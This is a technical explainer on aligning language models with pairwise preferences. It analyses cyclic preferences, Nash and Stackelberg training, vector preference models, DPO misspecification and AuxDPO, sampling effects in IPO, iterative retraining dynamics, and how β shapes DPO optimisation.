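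The Follower is also useful when a user rejects an answer and asks for another. If the three camps are equal in size and a user wants A, independent samples from the Nash policy produce A within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70% of the time. The Follower moves around the cycle instead, so it produces A within two attempts 67% of the time and always within three. A Nash policy that never repeated an answer would do equally well.

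Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a preference model trained on HelpSteer2. They compared it with RLOO, a reward-based reinforcement learning method, and with Nash-MD-PG, a form of Nash learning. The table shows how often the policy in each row beat the one in each column:

| | Starting model | RLOO | Nash-MD-PG | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.3% | – | 39.3% | 38.7% |
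| Nash-MD-PG | 72.1% | 60.7% | – | 49.7% |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | – |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |

These figures favor the game-based methods, but the judge was the same preference model that had judged the comparisons those methods were trained to win. The Follower also has an earlier answer to work from, but that alone doesn't explain its lead, because when Nash-MD-PG revised its own answers, the revision won only 49.3% of the time.

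A larger test started from Tulu 3, an eight-billion-parameter supervised model, and compared the Leader and Follower with an existing DPO model from the same starting point. Their win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, were 35.0% for the Leader, 44.6% for the Follower and 33.4% for DPO. Without the correction, DPO was ahead, and the rates were 25.6%, 34.5% and 40.2%. DPO also did better on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, scoring 75.2% against 71.7% for the Leader and 61.9% for the Follower. The two approaches learned from different feedback, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the game.

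### Vectors instead of scores

Both games need a preference function that can represent cycles. A network that reads two answers together can do this, but comparing K answers takes on the order of K² runs, and the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a general preference model, which reads each answer once and gives it a vector. In two dimensions, if answer i has the vector (a_i, b_i), the log-odds that i beats j are

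a_i b_j − b_i a_j.

Swapping the answers changes only the sign, as it should. If every answer has the same second coordinate, 1, the formula becomes a_i − a_j, which is Bradley–Terry. For the two-thirds cycle, three vectors of length 0.89 that point 120 degrees apart make all three log-odds equal to log 2. For vectors with more coordinates, the formula is a sum of several such terms, and with enough coordinates it can represent any table of preferences.

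On datasets built to contain cycles, the vector model predicted 100% of preferences correctly and Bradley–Terry predicted 50% to 63%. A model that gives each item a single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so Bradley–Terry could have reached at most 67% on complete cycles.

The vector model also did better on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with Gemma-2B-it as the base model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cycles can't explain these gains, because RewardBench has one preferred and one rejected answer per prompt, which a score can always order correctly. The extra flexibility may have helped in some other way. On the newer RewardBench 2, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* found almost no advantage. With the Llama model, Bradley–Terry scored 70.1% and the vector model scored 70.1% or 69.7%, depending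 on the number of dimensions.

The effect on trained policies is ambiguous. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* compares policies trained with vector and Bradley–Terry preference models in twelve settings. On AlpacaEval, the vector model gave a higher raw win rate and longer answers in all twelve, but after correction for length its win rate was lower in ten. In the most extreme case, its answers averaged 3,249 tokens, against 1,969 with Bradley–Terry.

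### Separating a ranking from a cycle

Two-dimensional vectors can't represent a cycle of three answers together with a fourth that beats all of them. In the plane, an answer beats those whose vectors lie less than 180 degrees counterclockwise from its own. The fourth answer would therefore need the other three vectors to lie on one side of a line through the origin, but three vectors that form a cycle surround the origin. More dimensions help, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle can't be represented together with an answer that beats every member of it.

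The paper therefore gives each answer both a score and a vector, and adds the two kinds of log-odds:

(s_i − s_j) + (cyclic term from the vectors).

If all the vectors have the same length, the cyclic term in the two-thirds cycle is at most 0.8. A fourth answer whose score is 3 points higher therefore beats each of the others at least 90% of the time, without changing the cycle among them. A complete table of log-odds splits uniquely into scores and a cyclic part if each answer's score is its average log-odds against all the answers and the cyclic part is the remainder. Training does not necessarily produce this split, which requires the vectors to average zero. In one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part probably included some of the ranking.

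On artificial data with a cycle and a dominant answer, the combined model learned faster and more accurately than a four-dimensional vector model. A two-dimensional vector model failed to capture the cycle, as expected from the geometry. On RewardBench 2, the combined model scored 57.6% with Gemma-2B-it, compared with 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the best vector model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 71.0%, 0.9 points above Bradley–Terry. Removing the constraint on vector length lowered the Llama score by 1.0 point in one configuration and raised it by 0.6 in another, so the 0.9-point gain is hard to distinguish from chance.

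The gains in policy training were larger. With preference models based on Gemma-2B-it, the full method won 46.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry and 42.1% for the vector model. But the full method mostly follows the ranking given by the score. It trains in rounds, and with the paper's main setting, the score has weight 1 + 1/√t in round t and the cyclic part has weight 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore has zero weight in the first round and a weight of only 0.42 in the third, compared with 1.58 for the score.

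### The case for keeping a single score

One can defend Bradley–Terry without believing that human values form a single scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a useful approximation that often works well. When three answers form a balanced cycle, the approximation distorts the preferences only slightly, because it gives the answers equal scores and none of them is a clear winner.

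The harder objection is that Bradley–Terry can fail to rank the majority's choice first even when preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two annotators rank A above B above C, and three rank C above A above B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two. But when all pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their average win rate, which is equivalent to an old voting rule called the Borda count. A's average is 70% and C's is 60%, so the model puts A first and predicts that A beats C 58% of the time. A may well be the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last and two annotators rank C last.

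Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, explain why reward-based training works so well even though it can miss an answer that beats all the others. They point out that each pair usually gets only one label. If every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label, the fit ranks answers by their number of wins. An answer that beats all n − 1 others has n − 1 wins and every other answer has at most n − 2, so the winner ranks first. The fit needs a small penalty on large scores to keep the winner's score finite, but the penalty doesn't change the order.

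This guarantee covers the response that wins in the labels, which may not be the one that wins in the population. Suppose that for each pair, we pick one of the five annotators at random to supply the label. A always beats B, and C beats each of them with probability 60%. The labels then show C beating both others 36% of the time, A beating both others 40% of the time, and a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. A network that pools many similar prompts will tend to fit the average win rates, which again puts A first.

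If a developer has several labels for each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing them with the majority label before fitting the scores. In the example, this gives C two wins, A one and B none, so C comes first. The change is simple and keeps the scalar reward, but it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous vote. Xiao and colleagues call the good behavior of current practice "largely incidental", because it depends on developers not paying for more labels.

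Preference data also provide less evidence for a cyclic component than for a score. Datasets with one pair per prompt can't reveal cycles within a prompt, so a vector model trained on them has little information for learning its cyclic component.

### What the alternatives cost

Game-based methods are still sensitive to small changes in the data. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a case where annotators are almost evenly divided between two answers. Without a KL penalty, both reward maximization and Nash learning always give the majority's answer, however small the majority. An answer whose support rises from 49.9% to 50.1% goes from probability 0 to probability 1. A KL penalty smooths this jump in both methods.

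Kim and colleagues also note that Nash learning can lower an answer's probability when the answer becomes more popular. For example, suppose 40% of annotators rank A above B above C, 20% rank B above C above A, 20% rank C above A above B, and 20% rank C above B above A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, so the equilibrium gives each answer a probability of one third. If the last group moves A from last place to second, A's majority over B grows to 80% and its result against C stays the same. Yet A's probability falls from 33% to 20%, while C's rises to 60%. C gains because B, the only answer that beats it, now loses to A by more. Ranking by average win rate never has this effect.

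DPO can learn from a fixed file of pairs, but the Nash and Stackelberg methods that Pásztor and colleagues tested have to generate new answers throughout training and evaluate them with a preference model. Pásztor and colleagues say a key limitation of both methods is that they need an accurate and representative preference function. If that function has learned false cycles from noisy labels, the policy will spread its probability over answers that annotators would not have considered equally good.

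## How the choice of compared pairs and the limits of the model change the result

In the earlier example of a balanced cycle among three answers, leaving out one pair turned a tie into a near-certain winner. Milder effects can happen whenever a model is misspecified, meaning it can't represent the process that produced the data. Training then finds the closest fit the model can represent, and which fit is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset.

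Preference training can be misspecified in two ways. People's preferences may not fit any single set of scores, as when they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Or their preferences may fit a set of scores that the language model can't express through its probabilities, because it has far fewer weights than there are possible answers.

### A projection weighted by the data

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO computes when labels are unlimited. Let p_ij be the true probability that judges prefer answer i to answer j, let n_ij be the share of the dataset that compares the two, and let Δ_ij be the trained margin of i over j. Minimizing the DPO loss is then the same as minimizing

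Σ n_ij KL(p_ij ‖ σ(βΔ_ij)),

where the sum runs over all pairs. The KL divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities p and q is p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)). The rest of the loss comes from the judges' own unpredictability, which no policy can change.

Gopalan and colleagues call this a weighted projection. The scores that a policy can express form a surface inside the larger space of all possible scores, and DPO searches that surface for the point nearest to the true scores. If the true scores lie on the surface, every term can be zero at once, and the weights n_ij don't matter as long as the comparisons connect all the answers. Otherwise, a better fit for one pair can mean a worse fit for another, and the weights determine which pair is fitted more closely.

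### Consistent preferences, reversed

In Gopalan and colleagues' example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so answer 2 is the best. The policy has a single adjustable weight θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

(e^θ, e^−θ, 1).

One can think of θ as formality. Answer 1 is formal, answer 2 is informal and answer 3 is neutral. Judges like the informal answer best and the neutral one least, but a policy that can only become more or less formal can't favor both the formal and informal answers over the neutral one.

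The reference policy has θ = 0 and gives each answer a probability of one third. The policy's score gap between answers 1 and 3 is βθ, and the gap between answers 2 and 3 is −βθ. Judges prefer answer 1 to answer 3 about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1. If almost all the data compare these two answers, training sets βθ to about 1, so θ is about 0.1 when β = 10. The table shows this result and those for other datasets. Its last row gives the result of maximizing the KL-penalized reward directly, using the true rewards and the same one-weight policy.

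| Training | θ | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all pairs 1–3 | 0.10 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.97 |
| DPO, almost all pairs 1–2 | −0.05 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 2.02 |
| DPO, almost all pairs 2–3 | −0.20 | 26.9% | 40.2% | 32.9% | 2.07 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.04 | 31.9% | 34.8% | 33.3% | 2.01 |
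| KL objective with true rewards | −0.05 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 2.02 |

When pair 1–3 dominates, the best answer becomes the least likely, and the expected reward falls below its starting value. The trained policy's scores imply that answer 1 beats answer 2 in 88% of comparisons, although judges prefer answer 2 in 73% of them. If the other two pairs are equally common, this reversal occurs once pair 1–3 makes up more than about 65% of the data.

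The reversal occurs in this example even though the labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly, contain no cycles and are unlimited in number, and training is assumed to find the exact minimum of the loss. More data with the same mix of pairs would give the same result. The reversal also goes further than likelihood displacement on a single pair, because answer 2 becomes less probable relative to an answer that judges like less.

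The fall in reward looks small because β = 10 keeps the policy close to its starting point. At β = 1, where θ is 1, the best answer's probability falls to 9% and the expected reward falls to 1.85. At β = 0.1, the policy gives answer 1 a probability above 99.99%. The expected reward returns to almost 2, but only because answer 1's reward happens to equal the starting average.

Maximizing the KL objective with the true rewards can't lower the expected reward below the starting policy's, however limited the policy is. The starting policy is always available and has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores higher on the objective must have at least as high an expected reward. DPO lacks this guarantee because its derivation assumes that the policy can represent π_opt. However, this comparison favors reinforcement learning because it assumes the true rewards are known. A reward model that can't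 represent the true scores would itself be a projection weighted by the data.

An earlier explanation for DPO's failures was poor coverage, meaning that the reference policy hardly ever produces some of the answers. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that in the worst case, a DPO policy can meet the paper's condition for accurate reward learning and still be arbitrarily far from the reference policy in KL divergence. Gopalan and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether DPO would ever return such a policy. DPO also fails in their own example, where coverage is good because the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third.

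### AuxDPO

To reduce the dependence on pair frequencies, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each answer in the dataset. The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(βΔ + δ_w − δ_l).

The δ values absorb the part of the true scores that the policy can't express. Without restrictions, they could absorb the scores entirely, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only values that, used as rewards, would not push the policy away from its starting point. In symbols, the average of δ(y)∇log π_ref(y) over the reference policy's answers must be zero, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights.

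In the three-answer example, the gradient is 1 for answer 1, −1 for answer 2 and 0 for answer 3. The condition therefore requires answers 1 and 2 to have the same δ but allows any δ for answer 3. With θ = −0.05, δ = 0 for answers 1 and 2, and δ = −1.5 for answer 3, the scores are −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. These scores reproduce all three true gaps exactly, so the pair frequencies no longer matter, and the policy is close to the optimum of the KL objective.

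The general argument for AuxDPO replaces the policy's scores with a straight-line approximation around the reference policy. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/β, because a larger β keeps the weights closer to their starting values. Gopalan and colleagues assume a β much larger than 1, whereas the default in the DPO paper is 0.1. The guarantee for AuxDPO needs this assumption, but the projection formula doesn't. The reversal doesn't need it either, because the score gaps in the example are exactly proportional to θ at every β.

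A second gap between theory and practice is the number of answers relative to the number of weights. The theory has one δ for every possible answer, far more than the model has weights, so many choices of δ satisfy the condition. A real dataset contains far fewer answers than a large model has weights, so the gradients for different answers will usually be independent. When they are, the only solution is δ = 0 everywhere, and AuxDPO turns back into DPO. The version for large models therefore replaces the condition with a penalty and keeps the δ values away from zero, so it is better seen as a heuristic suggested by the theory than as an application of it.

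By the same count, misspecification may not matter often for large models. A network with billions of parameters can probably fit every pair in a dataset of 100,000 without trading one off against another, so the weights n_ij would not affect how it fits those pairs. Trade-offs are more likely when training changes only a few parameters or stops early.

AuxDPO still did well in experiments. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on either UltraFeedback or questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten answer options per question, and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro questions. DPOP is the variant of DPO that takes effect when the preferred answer falls below its starting probability.

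| Training data | Before | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered accuracy on law questions from 27.3% to 23.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%. Another test checked whether each model scored the correct or preferred answer above the alternative. AuxDPO did better than DPO in all twelve combinations of three models, two benchmarks and two kinds of training data, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one.

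If limited capacity is the problem, AuxDPO should help most when few weights can change. Gopalan and colleagues report a clear advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter within it. But the results in the table come from training all the weights, where misspecification should matter least, so the δ values may also help in some other way, such as by reducing how far the policy has to move to fit each label. The experiments didn't vary how often each pair appeared and included no reinforcement-learning baseline, so they don't test the theory's main prediction about language models.

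### When the ranking depends on who meets whom

A policy with unlimited capacity has the same difficulty if no set of scores fits the preferences. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this case mainly for IPO, the alternative to DPO that keeps margins bounded. They give every answer its own free logit, allow any table of win probabilities, and assume that both answers in a pair come independently from the same sampling distribution. Their β is the inverse of the KL coefficient, which is called β here, so theirs appears below as 1/β.

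As derived earlier, IPO's optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(W(y)/β), where W(y) is the average probability that y is preferred to a sampled answer. Apart from the reference policy, the ranking of answers therefore depends only on W, and W depends on how often each answer is sampled for comparison.

The earlier example of five annotators shows how much this can matter. Two of them rank A above B above C, and three rank C above A above B. C beats each of the other answers by three votes to two, but A beats B unanimously. If B makes up a share b of the sampled answers, the difference between the average win rates of A and C is

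W(A) − W(C) = 0.5b − 0.1.

So A ranks first if B makes up more than 20% of the answers, and C ranks first if B makes up less. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, A is about twice as likely as C when b is one third, and C is about 1.6 times as likely as A when b is one tenth. The annotators have the same opinions in both cases. DPO with free logits switches at the same point, because its fitted scores also rank the answers by average win rate.

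Near-duplicate answers can unintentionally change which answer ranks first. If a dataset contains A, B and C in equal numbers, B's share is one third and A ranks first. Adding three slightly reworded copies of C lowers B's share to one sixth and moves C ahead of A, although the copies add almost no information. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard way of learning rewards is not robust to such additions. The problem is plausible in practice because language models often produce many versions of the same answer, such as a polite refusal. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a weighted loss that restores robustness, provided that win probabilities change only gradually as the text changes. In the example, giving the four versions of C the combined weight of one answer would return A to first place. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* adds that ignoring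 copies isn't always desirable when the original dataset is unrepresentative.

Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees first place to an answer that beats all the others. A distribution adapted to the preferences can. If nearly every sampled opponent is the winner itself, the winner gets about 50% against its own copies, and every other answer gets less than 50% against it. Choosing such a distribution requires some idea of the winner beforehand, but they point out that a well-trained model already tends to produce better answers more often.

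Preserving the entire majority ranking can be impossible. Suppose four answers have the majority ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, with these win rates:

| | beats 2 | beats 3 | beats 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 60% | 75% | 55% |
| Answer 2 | – | 95% | 75% |
| Answer 3 | – | – | 60% |

Answer 1 ranks above answer 2 only if answers 1 and 2 together are more than twice as common in the sample as answers 3 and 4. Answer 3 ranks above answer 4 only if answers 3 and 4 together are more than twice as common as answers 1 and 2, so no sample can produce both rankings.

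### Preferences that keep their order

IPO preserves the ranking under every sampling distribution if preferences are strongly transitive. This means that whenever i ranks above j and j above k,

P(i beats k) ≥ the larger of P(i beats j) and P(j beats k).

In both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V, if C usually beats A and A usually beats B, then C must beat B at least as often as C beats A and at least as often as A beats B. The five annotators' choices don't fit this pattern, because C beats A 60% of the time and A beats B every time, but C beats B only 60% of the time.

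Even when the sample doesn't change the order of the answers, it changes IPO's margins between them. Suppose preferences follow Bradley–Terry and three answers have scores of 1, 0 and −5. The two good answers beat the bad one more than 99% of the time, so comparisons with the bad answer hardly distinguish them. At β = 0.1, IPO gives the best answer a trained margin of 0.27 over the second if 90% of the sampled answers are bad, and 2.1 if only 10% are. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a few good answers rank above a long tail of bad ones, shifting the sample toward higher-ranked answers widens the gaps among the good ones and makes the policy less varied.

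In the same example, DPO's margin is 10 with either sample. Chen and colleagues prove that, with free logits and unlimited data, DPO's result does not depend on the sampling distribution if and only if preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Another drawback of IPO's bounded margins is therefore that they vary with the sample even when Bradley–Terry is correct.

The sampling of pairs also matters when each user has their own utilities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. For Nash learning, this ratio grows in proportion to how sharply users' choices respond to differences in utility, whichever pairs they compare. For RLHF and DPO with a KL constraint, it can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on how the developer samples the pairs. Typical losses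 may be much smaller than these worst cases.

### Rounds of retraining

So far the sample has been fixed. In iterative preference training, the developer generates new answers with the current model, collects judgments of them, trains the model on those judgments and repeats the process. Several studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that this works better than training once on a fixed dataset, because the comparisons continue to reflect what the model currently produces. But each version of the model then also affects which comparisons are used to train the next.

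Chen and colleagues describe such a process with two settings. Let q be the share of new answers that come from the latest policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. Let ρ be the weight of the latest policy in the next round's reference, with the rest on the original reference policy. With IPO, each round then gives

log π_(t+1)(y) = ρ log π_t(y) + (1−ρ) log π_ref(y) + W_t(y)/β + constant,

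where W_t(y) is the average win rate against the answers sampled in round t.

If preferences form a cycle, this process may never settle. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. When the policy favors A, most opponents are copies of A, so C does well and gains probability. As C becomes common, B does well, and then A again. Equal probabilities are a resting point, but with aggressive settings any small deviation from them grows. For a cycle in which every majority is 1/2 + a, with a uniform original reference and a uniform fixed source, this happens when

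ρ² + a²q²/(3β²) > 1.

For DPO, the second term is 16 times as large, because the log-odds change four times as fast as the win probability near an even split. The table applies both conditions to the two-thirds cycle, assuming all new answers come from the latest policy (q = 1).

| Weight of latest policy in the reference (ρ) | IPO oscillates below | DPO oscillates below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | β = 0.10 | β = 0.38 |
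| 0.9 | β = 0.22 | β = 0.88 |
| 1 | every β | every β |

At the usual β of 0.1, DPO would therefore oscillate on this cycle even with a fixed reference, while IPO would just about converge.

When preferences form a clear ranking, the danger is collapse onto one answer. Suppose there are only two answers and 70% of judges prefer the first. The difference between their average win rates is then 0.2, whatever the sample. With a uniform original reference, repeated rounds of IPO bring the log of the probability ratio to

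0.2 / (β(1−ρ)).

A single round with a KL coefficient of β(1−ρ) would give the same result. At β = 1, the preferred answer's probability is 55% if ρ is 0, 88% if ρ is 0.9, and nearly 100% if ρ is 0.99. If the latest policy fully replaces the reference, each round adds another 0.2 to the preferred answer's log-odds, and the other answer's probability approaches zero. A developer may refresh the reference to keep each step from being too large, but the total change still grows with each round.

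Chen and colleagues prove that collapse occurs for all strongly transitive preferences that meet a mild condition excluding ties. Their bound for ρ below 1 suggests that concentration depends on q/(β(1−ρ)), so raising q, by sampling more from the latest policy, should make collapse worse. But the factor q doesn't follow from the update rule, which gives the win-rate term its full weight even if all the answers come from a fixed source. In their simulations across many preference tables, raising q alone slightly increased the variety of the final policy.

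### Conditions for stability

IPO converges to a single policy from any starting point if

ρ + (q/(2β))·‖P − 1/2‖ < 1,

where ‖P − 1/2‖ is the spectral norm of the table of win probabilities after subtracting one half from each. Chen and colleagues describe this norm as a measure of the tendency to cycle, but clear rankings also make it large. For the two-thirds cycle with q = 1 and ρ = 0, the condition requires β above 0.14, somewhat higher than the 0.10 at which oscillation really starts. If the win rates are unknown, the norm for K answers is at most (K−1)/2. With four answers, β = 0.1 and a fixed reference, stability is then certain only if the latest policy supplies less than about 13% of the new answers.

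The condition for DPO depends on the rarest answer in the sample and is so strict that it offers little guidance. With four answers, a uniform fixed source, q = 0.5 and a fixed reference, it requires β above 128. DPO can be stable at much lower values of β, but the theorem doesn't show when.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result, because a policy can converge to nearly a single answer. The theory supports keeping some weight on the original reference and using a larger β. Mixing in answers from a fixed source helps reduce oscillation but doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

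To test these predictions, Chen and colleagues ran simulations on preference tables built from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. HelpSteer's annotators rated each answer on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. For each of 7,497 prompts, the researchers took four answers, picked a quality at random for each pair, and used the logistic function to turn the difference in ratings into a win probability. They kept 4,924 tables that were strongly transitive and 118 that contained a cycle. Only 1.6% of the prompts produced a cycle, even though switching qualities from pair to pair makes cycles more likely.

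Over 3,000 rounds of IPO, larger values of ρ or 1/β produced stronger oscillations on the cyclic tables and less varied final policies on the transitive ones. DPO behaved similarly, though on average ρ had little effect on the size of its oscillations. The researchers also replaced the exact win probabilities in two example tables with estimates from five simulated judgments per pair. This changed the results little when the settings were moderate. With aggressive settings, training was fragile in the sense used here, since a few different labels sampled from the same table led to very different paths, especially under DPO.

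Each policy in these simulations was a set of four probabilities for one prompt, not a trained language model, and every round reached the exact optimum. In a language model, incomplete training could dampen the oscillations, and shared weights could spread a change from one prompt to others.

### Supervised training is a projection too

With unlimited data, supervised fine-tuning minimizes

Σ_x w_x KL(data(·|x) ‖ π(·|x)),

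where w_x is the share of examples with prompt x and data(·|x) is the mix of target answers to it. A model that can't match every mix will fit the common prompts best, so dependence on the composition of the data is not special to DPO.

Supervised training on the same judgments can lower the expected reward more than DPO does. If the developer in the three-answer example fine-tunes the one-weight policy on the winners of comparisons between answers 1 and 3, the probability of answer 1 rises to 77%, the probability of the best answer falls to 4%, and the expected reward drops to 1.86. DPO at β = 10 lowered it only to 1.97, partly because the KL coefficient limited how far the policy moved.

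The two methods differ when the policy has a free logit for every answer. Suppose 98% of comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, and each of the other two pairs makes up 1%. Supervised training on the winners gives the best answer a probability of only 1.6%, because that answer seldom appears in the data. DPO at β = 1 gives it 67%, as it would with any other mix of the three pairs. The frequency of an answer is part of what supervised training is meant to reproduce. The frequency of a pair does not indicate which answer is better, and it affects DPO's result only when the model is misspecified, meaning that the policy cannot represent the true scores.

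When the supervised loss for a prompt is close to its minimum, the policy's output must resemble the target data. A DPO loss close to its minimum guarantees only that the policy predicts the choices on common pairs. With 98% of the data on pair 1–3, the one-weight policy comes within 0.02 of the lowest loss any policy could achieve, even though it ranks the best answer last. Reporting the loss separately for each kind of pair would reveal the problem, but only for pairs the dataset contains.

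The feedback loop in iterative training can also occur without a pairwise loss. Suppose a developer repeatedly samples two answers from the model, asks a judge to choose one, and fine-tunes on the winner. If the model learns the winners' distribution exactly, each round multiplies an answer's probability by twice its average win rate against the model's current answers. An answer that 70% of judges prefer to its only rival goes from 50% to 60%, 70% and 78% in three rounds and keeps rising toward 100%. If the preferences instead form a cycle in which each answer beats the next two-thirds of the time, the probabilities oscillate by growing amounts.

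## The KL coefficient and the stability of DPO

In some experiments, lowering β has left the policy closer to the reference, contrary to the textbook reading. That reading treats β as the penalty for leaving the reference policy, so a lower β always lets the policy move further. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes low values as aggressive and high values as conservative. Most of the formulas for β so far fit this reading because they describe a policy that has reached its optimum, where a smaller β requires a larger trained margin: a 75% preference takes a margin of 11 at β = 0.1 but 110 at β = 0.01. But a real run has a learning rate and a limited number of steps, and β affects each update as well as the optimum.

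### How β changes the step size

The DPO loss for one pair equals log(1 + exp(−βΔ)). Its derivative with respect to Δ is

−β exp(−βΔ) / (1 + exp(−βΔ)) = −βσ(−βΔ).

Training starts at Δ = 0, where the derivative is −β/2. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight by the learning rate times the gradient, so its first update is proportional to β. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first steps ten times smaller and puts the optimum ten times further away. If nothing else about the gradient changed, reaching the same loss would take a hundred times as many steps.

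*SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the factor β the scale and the factor σ(−βΔ) the saturation. With a larger β, the updates from a pair start larger and shrink toward zero at a smaller margin. Multiplying a pair's loss by a constant changes only the scale, so no fixed weight can reproduce a change in β. In IPO, the alternative with bounded margins, β has the opposite effect on the scale. The derivative of the IPO loss at the start is −1/β, so lowering β makes the first steps larger.

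β also mixes the KL penalty with an assumption about the annotators, as Kruzhilov (2026) explains in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. Let λ be the KL coefficient in the original objective and c the size of the judges' noise. At the optimum, the reward gap between two answers is λΔ, and judges pick the better one with probability σ(λΔ/c). The β in the DPO loss is therefore λ/c. The usual derivation sets c to 1, which makes β and λ equal, but the labels can't separate the two. A β of 0.1 could mean a KL coefficient of 0.1 with noise 1, or 0.2 with noise 2. Judges with twice the noise therefore double the effective penalty, as in the earlier example of hurried judges. Halving β would restore it, but under SGD this would also halve the first steps.

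### Where training stops

Kruzhilov combines the effects of β on the optimum and on the steps in a simple model. Suppose that updates to a pair become negligible once the size of the derivative falls below a tolerance τ, which stands for gradient noise, a falling learning rate and limited training time all at once. Training then stops when βσ(−βΔ) = τ, and solving for the margin gives

Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

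If β is 2τ or less, the derivative is no larger than the tolerance from the start, so the policy never changes. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. For larger β, Δ* rises to a peak and then falls roughly as log(β/τ)/β. The peak is at β ≈ 4.6τ, where v = β/τ − 1 satisfies log v = 1 + 1/v (v ≈ 3.59).

To test the model, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open language model, on HelpSteer3, using SGD with the same learning rate for every β. A tolerance of about 0.0006 fits these runs. At β = 0.001, the derivative starts at 0.0005, below the tolerance, so the model predicts no movement. It predicts a Δ* of 500 × log 2.33, or 424, at β = 0.002, and 100 × log 15.7, or 275, at β = 0.01. The table compares these and other predictions with measurements on held-out pairs, mostly averaged over several seeds.

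| β | Predicted Δ* | Measured mean Δ | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

On the textbook reading, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.0005 should multiply the margins by twenty, but the mean margin fell from 75 to 16. The stopping model correctly predicts the shape of the relationship between β and the margin. It predicts a margin 35% lower at β = 0.01 than at 0.002. The measured mean margin was 38% lower, and the KL per token was 35% lower.

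The measured margins in the middle of the range are only about 30% of Δ*, so the absolute sizes are well off. Kruzhilov treats Δ* as a ceiling for a single idealized pair, so a lower average over many pairs is expected. Kruzhilov also estimated τ from the same runs, so the agreement on the peak's location is not independent evidence.

Even in the dead zone, at β = 0.001, the policy moved further from the reference than it did at β = 0.02, where the KL per token was 0.29. Limited training time alone would explain this better than a tolerance would. If a pair's margin Δ grows at a rate proportional to βσ(−βΔ) for a fixed time, the final margin is roughly proportional to β when β is small, but it still peaks at the β for which βΔ reaches 2. On this account, training is slow when β is small, and more steps would shift the peak toward smaller β. Kruzhilov notes that the peak depends on keeping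 the learning rate fixed, and that raising it in proportion to 1/β largely removes the peak.

### What adaptive optimizers hide

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of SGD. These optimizers divide the average gradient of each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If β multiplies every gradient, it appears in both quantities and cancels. It fails to cancel only when the gradients are no longer much larger than the small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

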